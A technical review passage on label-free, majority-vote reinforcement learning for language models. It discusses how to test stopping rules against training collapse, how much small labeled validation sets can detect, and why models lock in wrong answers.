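How often to check depends on how fast a model can collapse. Jianzhe Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models to write code in ten consecutive campaigns of 20 steps, rewarding programs that a grader judged correct. The decline typically began near step 17, so a check at the end of each campaign came too late to prevent it. The reward was based on correct outcomes, so collapse is not unique to label-free training.

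The other two measures are the rates of missed collapses and false alarms. A missed collapse is a run in which accuracy falls by more than a stated margin and the rule never stops training. A false alarm is a stop after which accuracy would have risen more than the margin above that of the checkpoint the rule kept. With a margin of 2 points, the stop in the second log is a false alarm, but the stop in the first is not.

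Estimating these rates takes more runs than most papers have. If a rule raises no false alarms in ten healthy runs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With 30 healthy runs and no false alarms, the upper limit is about 10%. A test also needs both healthy and collapsing runs, because a rule that always stops early would look good if every run collapsed.

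### Designing a fair test

A fair test has five steps:

1. Write down the complete rule before the runs start, including its thresholds, its smoothing and how it picks the checkpoint.
2. Train several models on several datasets with several seeds, and continue every run well past the point where the rule would stop.
3. Apply the rule to the logs and record its choices.
4. Only then use the true answers to score all checkpoints.
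5. Compare the rule with the last checkpoint, a fixed budget and a small labeled validation set.

The fixed budget has to be chosen on runs other than the ones it is tested on, or it would have an unfair advantage. One way is to leave out one run at a time, find the budget with the lowest average regret on the rest, and apply it to the run left out.

Chang and colleagues followed much of this design in their second experiment on supervised fine-tuning. They fixed the protocol before training 12 new models and chose the checkpoints before scoring them on 4,000 separate test questions. They computed intervals by resampling whole configurations (combinations of model, data and training method), because runs that differ only in their seed are not independent evidence about new configurations.

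In their mathematics runs, checkpoints selected by labeled validation accuracy did better than the last checkpoint in 9 of 19 configurations and worse in the other 10, so testing a single configuration is not enough to tell which choice is better.

Results from too few seeds can also mislead. Jianzhe Lin tested an early-stopping rule that starts each campaign from the best checkpoint of the previous one and runs it for three steps more than the previous campaign took to reach that checkpoint. The rule picks the best checkpoint using measured success rates, so it is not label-free. With a 7-billion-parameter model and plain REINFORCE, it raised the final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%. With GRPO, the average fell from 20.7% without the rule to 17.0% with it. Two of the three GRPO seeds improved, but in the third the model collapsed during the last campaign.

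Jianzhe Lin gives a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.0% to 28.1% for that last average. A percentile bootstrap redraws the seeds many times and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages. With three seeds, 1 in 27 redraws (3.7%) consists only of the worst seed, so the interval runs from the worst result to the best. It doesn't measure how often such a late collapse would happen in further runs.

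### Stopping with 1% of the answers

The strongest simple competitor is a small set of questions with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, or about 174 questions, and used them only to decide when to stop, so the reward remained label-free. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out test sets, and the step chosen with the 174 questions gave close to the best accuracy on each set.

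The evidence for this is a set of curves for one model on DAPO, with no regret figure. But the decline in that run was so large that a rough estimate of the peak was good enough. The result also sets a demanding standard for label-free rules, since the alternative is answering just 174 questions.

The peaks may have coincided because the test sets were all competition mathematics. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at different times for different tasks, though it used a different kind of training, in which small models learned to imitate a larger teacher model on multi-step tasks, including household chores in a text simulation. One model's success at "look" tasks peaked at update 15 and later fell from 74.2% to 28.0%. "Clean" tasks peaked at update 25 and fell to 50.0%, while "cool" and "heat" tasks peaked at update 30 and stayed level.

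No single checkpoint keeps all of those gains. When training mixes tasks, the validation questions should therefore have the same mix as the intended use, and the evaluation should report regret for each task as well as on average.

### What small labeled sets can detect

If a model's accuracy is 60%, the standard error of a measurement with n questions is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 174 questions, this standard error is 3.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two checkpoints is √2 times as large if they answer different questions, but much smaller if they answer the same ones. For example, if each checkpoint answers each question once, and 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, about equally often in each direction, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10/n), where n is the number of questions.

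Sampling 32 answers per question, as Shafayat and colleagues did for their test sets, reduces the noise further. The last column shows the result if the true change in a question's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions and the sampling noise is the largest that 32 answers can produce.

| Labeled questions | One accuracy | Difference, new questions | Difference, same questions | Same questions, 32 answers each |
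|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 174 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

All values are standard errors in percentage points. A change of about two standard errors is reasonably clear, so a drop of 9 points would be noticeable with 50 fixed questions and one answer each, as would a drop of 3 points with 174 questions and 32 answers each.

Even the smallest of these sets would detect a full collapse. In Ye and colleagues' MATH run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, a drop of more than four standard errors if each checkpoint is tested on 50 new questions. A labeled set also requires no assumption about how the model fails, so it would reveal a collapse into many different wrong answers, which answer concentration can miss.

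Locating the exact peak is much harder. Detecting a 1-point difference with one answer per question would require about 4,000 fixed questions under the same assumptions. This precision is rarely worth the effort, because picking the worse of two checkpoints that differ by 1 point lowers accuracy by only 1 point.

Chang and colleagues measured how much a larger labeled validation set helps when training does not collapse. Increasing the set from 32 examples to about 310 in the mathematics runs improved the selected checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points, and increasing it from 32 to 1,024 in the commonsense runs improved it by 0.87 points. These gains are small partly because the checkpoints had similar accuracy. In the original set of runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points.

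The measurements require a moderate amount of computation. Sampling 32 answers to each of 174 questions produces 5,568 responses, about as many as 11 training steps produce in the setup of Shafayat and colleagues. Measuring every 100 steps would therefore add about 11% to the sampling.

### How noise creates a peak

Taking the highest score among many checkpoints overstates the true peak, because that score is usually partly luck. The overstatement is largest on short exams such as AIME, which has 30 questions.

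Suppose training changes nothing at all. The model solves ten of the 30 questions 70% of the time, ten of them 20% of the time and the other ten never, so its true accuracy is always 30%. With one answer per question, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

√((10 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8) / 30²) = 0.064

or 6.4 points. The highest of 20 independent measurements is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 checkpoints will therefore appear to have an accuracy of about 42%, although no checkpoint is better than any other.

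This noise also distorts tests of stopping rules. Here every rule has a true regret of zero, but a rule that picks a checkpoint without using these scores would have an average regret of 12 points when measured against the apparent peak. It makes a good label-free rule look bad and makes selection with the test labels look better than it is.

Sampling 32 answers per question reduces the inflation to about 2 points. It is better to use two independent sets of answers, one to choose the oracle checkpoint and the other to score it. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a checkpoint may also happen to suit those particular questions, and a second set of questions is needed to remove this advantage. When Chang and colleagues split their test questions this way, nearly all of the best checkpoint's apparent advantage over the last one disappeared.

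Short tests also make it hard to compare rules. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on school-level word problems and tested it on AMC 2023. The checkpoints with the highest validation reward averaged 52.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points across three seeds, and the last checkpoints averaged 47.5%. The standard error of the first average alone is about 8 points, so the 5-point gap is weak evidence that selection helped. They don't report the best checkpoint's accuracy, so we can't tell how far below it any rule fell.

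### Published scores that assume labels

Many published results for label-free training are scores at or near the oracle peak. Zhang and colleagues chose checkpoints by validation accuracy and classified a run as a collapse only if its accuracy fell from the start. They therefore reported the peak score for a run that improved and then lost all its gains.

This is a reasonable way to measure how much a reward can improve a model, but choosing checkpoints without labels could have changed their conclusions. For Qwen3-8B, the length penalty beat training with true answers by only 0.5 points, so a label-free stopping rule with a regret above 0.5 points would have reversed that order. For Qwen3-1.7B the lead was 1.7 points, so reversing it would have required a regret above 1.7 points.

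In the teacher-student training mentioned above, the choice of checkpoint can change how two teachers compare. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter student reached 32.7% after 200 steps with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and 29.2% with a 14-billion-parameter one, so the smaller teacher is clearly the better choice for someone who keeps the last checkpoint. The best checkpoints up to that step were almost equal, at 33.4% with the smaller teacher and 33.5% with the larger. The paper presents these peaks as reference values found in hindsight and distinguishes them from checkpoints selected on a validation set.

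The oracle peak of one method is a demanding baseline for another. Zhong and colleagues compared the final checkpoints of their method with the best intermediate checkpoints of ordinary training, and theirs were better in all six settings. Picking checkpoints in hindsight favored ordinary training. But only their method used the true outcome of each attempt to decide which actions to protect.

### The nearest direct measurement

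No published study seems to have tested label-free stopping rules against the true accuracy peak for majority-vote training on a fixed question set. Studies of individual signals don't make this comparison. Lin and colleagues, for instance, show that flip rate changes before accuracy does, but they don't show how much accuracy a rule based on flip rate would preserve.

The closest result comes from Wang and colleagues' study of models that write their own training questions. Their rule stops training when the latest round of text contains little that is new, as measured by a small language model. They compared the rule with the last round, labeled validation and the oracle peak on six runs, each with a different self-training method. The first four columns of numbers below are regrets computed from the MATH accuracies they report, except that the regrets for the budget use the scores they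 give for round 8.

| Method | Last round | Label-free rule | Labeled validation | Budget of 8 rounds | Peak round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 14.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.71 | 4 |
| STaR | 9.06 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9 |
| SPIN | 10.14 | 0.94 | 0.00 | Not given | 7 |
| AZR | 6.69 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 9 |
| R-Zero | 4.42 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 9 |
| R-Diverse | 4.44 | 1.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 8 |
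| Mean | 8.14 | 0.83 | 0.14 | – | 7.7 |

The label-free rule avoided about 90% of the accuracy loss from keeping the last round, and labeled validation avoided about 98%. The label-free rule's mean regret of 0.83 points is good for a method that needs no answers.

Stopping every run after the same number of rounds is a harder baseline to beat, and Wang and colleagues did not include one. On four of the five runs with a known round-8 score, stopping after eight rounds would have done at least as well as the rule. The exception is Vanilla, which peaked at round 4, and the rule's lead there is large enough to make it better overall, whatever SPIN scored at round 8. But Vanilla used true answers to judge the model's solutions, so the rule's clearest advantage comes from a run that wasn't label-free.

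The eight-round budget relies on hindsight, because finding that the runs peaked at round 7.7 on average requires labels. The comparison still suggests that much of the benefit comes from stopping at a reasonable round, even if it is the same for every run. Adapting the stop to each run helps when one run peaks much earlier than the others.

The signal fell below its threshold before the peak in all six runs, by one to four rounds. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. All six runs eventually declined, so the experiment can't measure how often the rule would stop a run that was going to keep improving.

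Wang and colleagues also tested when the alarm fails by switching a run from mathematics to programming while keeping the small model fitted to the mathematics text. The alarm came two rounds after the peak. When they refitted the small model on the first round of programming text, the alarm came one round before the peak. A rule validated on one kind of question may need to be recalibrated for another.

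The amount of text per round mattered less. When one run's data was resampled 1,000 times, 94% of the full-size samples gave the original stopping round. With a quarter of the data, 78% did, and none was off by more than two rounds. Resampling measures only the noise in one run's signal, so it is a much weaker test than repeating the training with new seeds.

More familiar signals did worse in the Vanilla run. Wang and colleagues logged reward variance, the entropy of the model's predictions and two measures of how varied its text was, but all four fluctuated without indicating the decline. This evidence comes from only one run, and the researchers plotted the signals without building a stopping rule from them.

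### Earlier tests on image classifiers

Researchers have studied the same selection problem on a much larger scale with image classifiers. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a classifier learns from labeled images of one kind, such as photographs, and adapts to unlabeled images of another, such as drawings. A validator is a score used to rank the resulting checkpoints without labels for the new images.

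In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (2021), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found that the validators then in use correlated poorly with true accuracy. Choosing checkpoints with them reduced accuracy by more than the differences between the adaptation methods. Their follow-up, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), compared eight validators on a million checkpoints. Two of the three new validators performed best in various settings, but in many cases a baseline method performed best.

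Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) later found a similar result for test-time adaptation in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*. When they selected each method's settings without the test labels, some recent methods did worse than older ones. Label-free selection worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but only strategies with some supervision, such as a few labeled test images or the original training data, worked consistently.

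## Why a run can settle on wrong answers without an alarm

A reliable stopping rule may require some supervision, because a model can become certain of wrong answers while its outputs look the same as in a successful run.

### Two worlds with the same outputs

If two training runs used the same model, questions and random seed, and only the correct answers differed, every rollout, update and checkpoint would be identical, because the pseudo-reward doesn't depend on the correct answers. A rule that uses only the model's outputs would therefore select the same checkpoint in both runs, even if accuracy peaked at different steps.

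Suppose a model is trained on 100 questions with two possible answers each. For every question, it starts with a probability of 0.6 on one answer, and training gradually raises this to 1. The answer that starts at 0.6 is correct on 70 questions in world A and on only 30 in world B.

| Probability of the favorite | Accuracy in world A | Accuracy in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 54% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 38% |
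| 1.0 | 70% | 30% |

The best checkpoint is the last one in world A and the first one in world B. Stopping at 0.8 leaves accuracy 8 points below the best checkpoint in each world. Stopping earlier or later shrinks this gap, or regret, in one world and widens it equally in the other, because the two regrets always add up to 16 points. No label-free rule can therefore guarantee a regret below 8 points in both worlds. Adding signals doesn't help, since entropy, response length and drift are also identical in the two worlds.

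In mathematics the correct answer follows from the question, so the same question can't have different correct answers in two worlds. But two different sets of questions can produce the same logs, and a rule based only on the logs can't distinguish them. A program that checks the answers sometimes can. For example, He et al. trained models on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value, and a program can check an answer by evaluating the expression. Such a check provides information about correctness that the votes don't contain, so it serves as a label.

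### The assumption that a rule needs

Without such a check, a rule depends on an assumption about how confidence relates to correctness. In the example, it would be enough to know that the favorite is correct on more than half of the questions, because accuracy then rises as the favorites gain probability. In the samples that Yu and colleagues drew from untrained models, answers with more votes were more often correct, which supports a weaker version of this assumption.

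The assumption also has to hold throughout training. If 10% of the majority answers change by step 200, the changes could be mostly corrections or mostly new errors, and the two-worlds argument applies to them again. Checking the starting model against labels doesn't show which they are.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a related result about classifiers applied to a new kind of data in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A researcher who knows everything about the labeled training data and the new inputs, but has no labels for those inputs, can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on them only if further assumptions fix how likely each label is for each input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also construct the best possible classifier. No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of change in the data.

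Their example uses two overlapping groups of inputs. Suppose the groups are centered at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, the groups are the same size, with label 0 for the first and label 1 for the second. In the new data, 90% of the inputs come from the group around −1. If each group has kept its label, a classifier that always predicts 0 has an error of 10%. Alternatively, the probability of each label at a given position may have stayed the same, so that an input at 0 still has a 50% chance of either label. The same classifier then has an error of 28%, even though the unlabeled data are identical in both cases.

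Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating accuracy, called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a classifier is 60% accurate on labeled data, the method finds the confidence level that 60% of those examples exceed. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the fraction of examples above that level. In tests on image and text classifiers, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

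The method assumes that the classifier stays fixed while the data changes, but label-free training changes the model and makes it more confident. If the threshold were a vote share of 0.7, full sharpening would raise every question's vote share above it, and the estimate would be 100% in both world A and world B. Resetting the threshold would require new labeled measurements at each checkpoint.

### The early race between two answers

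The convergence theorem of He and colleagues assumes that a question's majority answer never changes. Hwang, Park and colleagues (*The Race Is Decided Early!*, 2026) calculate how often another answer overtakes the majority answer. They give each possible answer a score, and the answer's probability is proportional to e^score. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30, the gap between their scores is ln(0.35/0.30) = 0.15.

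Each training step samples a small group of answers and rewards the most frequent one. When two answers are about equally likely, chance often decides the vote, so the gap between them grows and shrinks. But the leading answer wins slightly more often, and each win increases its lead. Chance matters most at the start, and later the leader wins almost every vote.

In the simplest version, each answer has its own independent score. Let ζ be the initial gap and η the effective step, which is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly an update changes the gap. For small steps, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

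P(Z > ζ / (σ√η))

where Z is a standard normal variable and σ measures the voting noise that accumulates during the race. The square root appears because the race takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. Each step adds noise proportional to η, and independent noise over 1/η steps adds up to η × √(1/η) = √η.

In a simulated example with ten options, eight samples per step and step size η = 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of runs, as the formula predicts. This corresponds to an initial gap of 0.52 times the noise scale σ√η. The table applies the formula to the same initial gap with other step sizes.

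| Effective step η | Initial gap ÷ noise scale | Runner-up's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.26 | 40% |
| 0.02 | 0.52 | 30% |
| 0.005 | 1.05 | 15% |
| 0.00125 | 2.10 | 2% |

A lower learning rate therefore favors the answer that leads initially, whether or not it is correct. At η = 0.02, the model settles on a wrong answer in 30% of runs if the initial leader is correct, and in 70% if the runner-up is correct. The vote share approaches 100% in both cases.

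The winning answer is also usually settled well before a vote-share alarm would go off. In the simulations, the lead usually changed for the last time long before either answer was close to certain. Hwang and colleagues call a question decided once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. They continued some of their real training runs for 300 steps, and the leading answer was not overtaken on any of the 1,792 decided questions. Waiting for a locked-in wrong answer to correct itself is therefore unlikely to work in this setup.

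### Spillover from the other answers

A network computes the scores of all answers from the same parameters, so pushing down the eight losing options also changes the scores of the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues call this effect spillover. If it lowers one leader's score more than the other's, the gap between them changes even when both win the same number of votes. In one example, the two leaders were tied and the other answers held 20% of the probability. The average vote favored neither leader, but the shared parameters made one leader's score rise three times as much as the other's.

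The corrected formula adds the accumulated shift s to the initial gap:

P(Z > (ζ + s) / (σ√η))

A negative s raises the runner-up's chance. The median size of the shift, in units of the noise scale, was 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.12 for Llama-3.2-1B. In the example with a 30% chance, a shift of 0.73 would raise the runner-up's chance to 58% or lower it to 10%, depending on its direction.

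A lower learning rate doesn't remove this effect. It shrinks the noise but leaves the shift about the same, so spillover determines the winning answer more often. The initially favored answer can then lose almost every time because of how the network's parameters connect it to the losing answers.

### Tests on multiple-choice questions

Hwang and colleagues tested the theory on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning exam with up to ten options per question. They chose 500 ten-option questions for each of the three models and had it answer with a single letter. Most runs trained on one question until a letter reached 95%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading letter was wrong and the runner-up correct on 113 of the 500 questions.

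Before training, they measured how strongly the letters' scores influenced one another and simulated each race 2,000 times. They then compared the predictions with the real winners using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The table covers runs whose winner was uncertain in advance and in which a preliminary check found only two serious contenders.

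| Model | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |

The formula does about as well as a coin flip for the two smaller models if it leaves out spillover, but nearly matches the simulation once spillover is included. The simulation also beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes using the starting probabilities. This is strong evidence that the outcome depends on measurable properties of the starting network. The predicted probabilities themselves are less reliable. They are somewhat too extreme for the two smaller models and too cautious for the larger Qwen model.

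Training on several questions together made the initially leading answer less likely to win. In sets of 64 questions, that answer won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without sharing between questions. The simulation predicted 67%, and it also closely predicted which answer letters would become more common across the set. This supports the view that updates on one question can push others toward the same answer.

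The experiments don't cover long reasoning, where the final answer depends on the text before it. They used LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The theory assumes that LoRA's changes to the model stay small until the race is decided. The training used no clipping, KL penalty or exploration bonus. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a mathematics run with 1,000-token solutions.

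Even a perfect forecast would only show which answer the run will settle on, and that answer could still be wrong. A forecast could help find questions whose outcome is still open, which Hwang and colleagues suggest are the best ones to target with labels or extra exploration.

### Counting learned and damaged questions

Average accuracy can also hide wrong lock-in, because it shows only the net change. In the toy set from the first section, sharpening raises accuracy on 60 of the questions, which adds 24 points to the average, and lowers it on the other 40, which removes 8. The average therefore rises by 16 points.

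Lin and colleagues tried to count such gains and losses in real runs. They compared each problem's share of correct responses over the first three checkpoints with its share over the last five.

| Category | Correct at the start | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Always Right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower |
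| Marginal Degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower |
| Marginal Stable | 15% to 70% | At most 15 points lower, or higher |
| Always Wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

The paper reports that across three models on MATH-500 and AIME 2025, 44.5% of problems were Stable Always Right, 21.6% were Degraded and 0.7% were Learned, or about 31 Degraded problems for every Learned one.

These definitions make losses much easier to record than gains. A problem that improves from 20% to 100% counts as Marginal Stable, and one that improves from 10% to 45% counts as Always Wrong. But a problem that falls from 95% to 70% counts as Degraded, although most responses are still correct. The same problem also meets the definition of Stable Always Right, so the categories overlap even though the paper calls them mutually exclusive.

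The pooled figure also comes mostly from one model on one exam. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had 269 of its MATH-500 problems (53.8%) in the Degraded category, about 78% of all the Degraded cases in the pool. On the same exam, Qwen3-4B had 0.8% of its problems in the Degraded category and 0.4% in the Learned category.

The Llama count conflicts with the accuracy that Lin and colleagues report for the same model. The Degraded problems lost 63 points on average, so their average accuracy ended at 37% or lower. Another 36.4% of the problems were Always Wrong, and these started below 15% and didn't change on average. If all the remaining problems ended as high as their categories allow, accuracy on the whole exam would be at most 31%. The reported accuracy is 52.1%, up from 43.9% before training. The Qwen2.5-7B figures conflict in the same way, with a maximum of 74% and a reported accuracy of 81.0%.

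The reported accuracies might come from earlier checkpoints than the category counts. If so, most of the damage happened after those accuracies were measured, so it was not hidden in the average. Until someone explains the conflict, the Llama figures are poor evidence that average accuracy can stay stable despite losses on half of the problems.

Comparisons between methods are somewhat more informative because they use the same definitions. TTRL-Guard, which adjusts training when a question's majority answer flips often, reduced the combined share of the two degraded categories from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama on MATH-500 and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. But accuracy was only 5.2 points higher than with plain majority voting for Llama, and 1.0 point higher for Qwen. Based on the category counts, the difference for Llama should have been about 18 points.

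Counting both corrections and new errors gives a more favorable picture of early training. In the 20-step run by Wilson and colleagues, corrected majority answers clearly outnumbered new errors on hard held-out problems, but a run this short doesn't rule out heavy losses later.

### When wrong votes still help

Wrong lock-in on the training questions can also lead someone to mistakenly stop a run that is still improving. In the experiment by He and colleagues on 32 questions with wrong majority votes, someone who had the correct answers would probably have stopped the run, even though accuracy on other exams was improving.

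The paper shows these gains only as curves, and the experiment did not include a run with a reward unrelated to the answers. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models, which were used in both papers, can improve even with such a reward. Part of the gain may therefore have come from learning to present or finish answers properly.

Wilson and colleagues offer another explanation for why wrong votes can do little harm. Each update sums the gradients from all questions in the batch. The gradients from correct labels partly share a direction, such as toward more careful reasoning, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. If the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of that number.

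Let a fraction ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong votes, and let ρ be the average alignment between correct gradients. If a wrong vote's error is as large as a typical correct gradient, the sideways part of the update has a relative size of

√(ε / (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

compared with the correct update. With ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.02, this is 0.43 for 32 questions and 0.22 for 256. Larger batches therefore dilute unrelated errors, even if the share of wrong votes stays the same.

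Measurements on Qwen3-4B-Base are consistent with this account. Correct gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions where the vote was right, while the errors were no more aligned than those from a random reward. The majority answer was wrong on 76 questions in the first batch. To a first approximation, the full update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the other questions in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

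Another test changed some of the true rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either at random or by a rule based on response length. The rule withheld the reward from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the estimated cosine between the resulting average update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

| Approximate share of rewards changed | At random | By response length |
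|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(A true cosine can't exceed 1, so the values above 1 reflect sampling error.) The same number of wrong rewards can be almost harmless or reverse the direction of training, so label accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a run improves.

However, the theory may not explain the 32-question experiment. The shared signal dominates only in batches of more than roughly 37 to 50 questions. The experiment also used the same 32 questions, all with wrong voted answers, at every step, so its errors could build up. Errors added up slightly faster than unrelated ones would even over nine steps of the run by Wilson and colleagues, which used new questions at each step.

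A shared error doesn't have to raise answer concentration. For example, if a model always fails to convert units, all its samples for a question could agree on a wrong number, and that number could differ across hundreds of questions.

### Removing the wrong votes

*When Self-Belief Misleads* tests more directly whether wrong votes cause collapse. It compares training on true answers, on majority votes, and on majority votes with zero weight given to every question where the vote is wrong. The third version needs true answers to identify those questions, so it is a diagnostic and not a label-free method.

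When three Qwen3 base models were trained on ordinary majority votes, their accuracy on mathematics rose and then fell sharply. Label accuracy was already declining before the sharp fall. Masking the wrong votes kept accuracy stable. The paper reports the same pattern for Phi-4-mini-instruct and for logic puzzles, but it shows these results as curves and does not measure how much of the decline masking prevents.

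The masking experiment is good evidence that collapse depends on wrong votes. But it can't distinguish the damage caused by initial errors from the damage caused by later ones, because masking removes both. Every remaining vote is correct, so the rewards on the remaining questions are exactly what true answers would give. If the model starts answering 1 to everything, masking removes nearly all of those votes, and the tendency can no longer reinforce itself.

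The two studies cover different stages of training, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that wrong votes cancel out. Wilson and colleagues followed 20 steps of 256 questions each, or 5,120 in total, while the masking experiments ran for two passes through DAPO, or about 35,000 questions. Errors could be unrelated at first and become aligned as the model develops shared habits, but nobody has measured gradient alignment through a complete collapse.

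Some wrong votes also do more damage than others. *When Self-Belief Misleads* measures this with the Corrective Advantage Gap, the distance between the advantages computed from the true answer and those computed from the vote:

gap = √(Σ (A_i − Â_i)²)

Here A_i is the advantage of rollout i under the true answer, and Â_i is its advantage under the majority answer. The gap is zero when the majority answer is correct. In the earlier example, five of eight rollouts answered 12, two answered 15 and one answered 7.

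| True answer | Correct rollouts | Corrective Advantage Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 5.28 |
| 7 | 1 | 4.88 |
| None of these | 0 | 2.83 |

The gap is larger when some rollouts are correct, because majority voting then penalizes correct answers that true labels would reward. When no rollout is correct, true labels would produce no update, so the gap reflects only the unwanted update toward the majority answer.

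When researchers could correct only a limited number of wrong votes, correcting those with the largest gaps greatly reduced collapse. Choosing wrong votes at random, or by the model's uncertainty, did not prevent it. This suggests that the number of wrong votes is a poor measure of the risk of collapse, even for someone who knows which votes are wrong.

The gap can't be used as a label-free alarm because computing it requires the true answer. The paper's practical method, CARE, trains small classifiers to predict which votes are unreliable and which of those would have a large gap. It requests true answers for 20% of the questions in each batch, keeps the votes it considers most reliable and discards the rest. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for majority voting and 41.1% for training with all true answers. On DAPO, 20%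 is about 3,500 labeled questions per pass, roughly 20 times as many as Shafayat and colleagues needed to choose a good stopping point.
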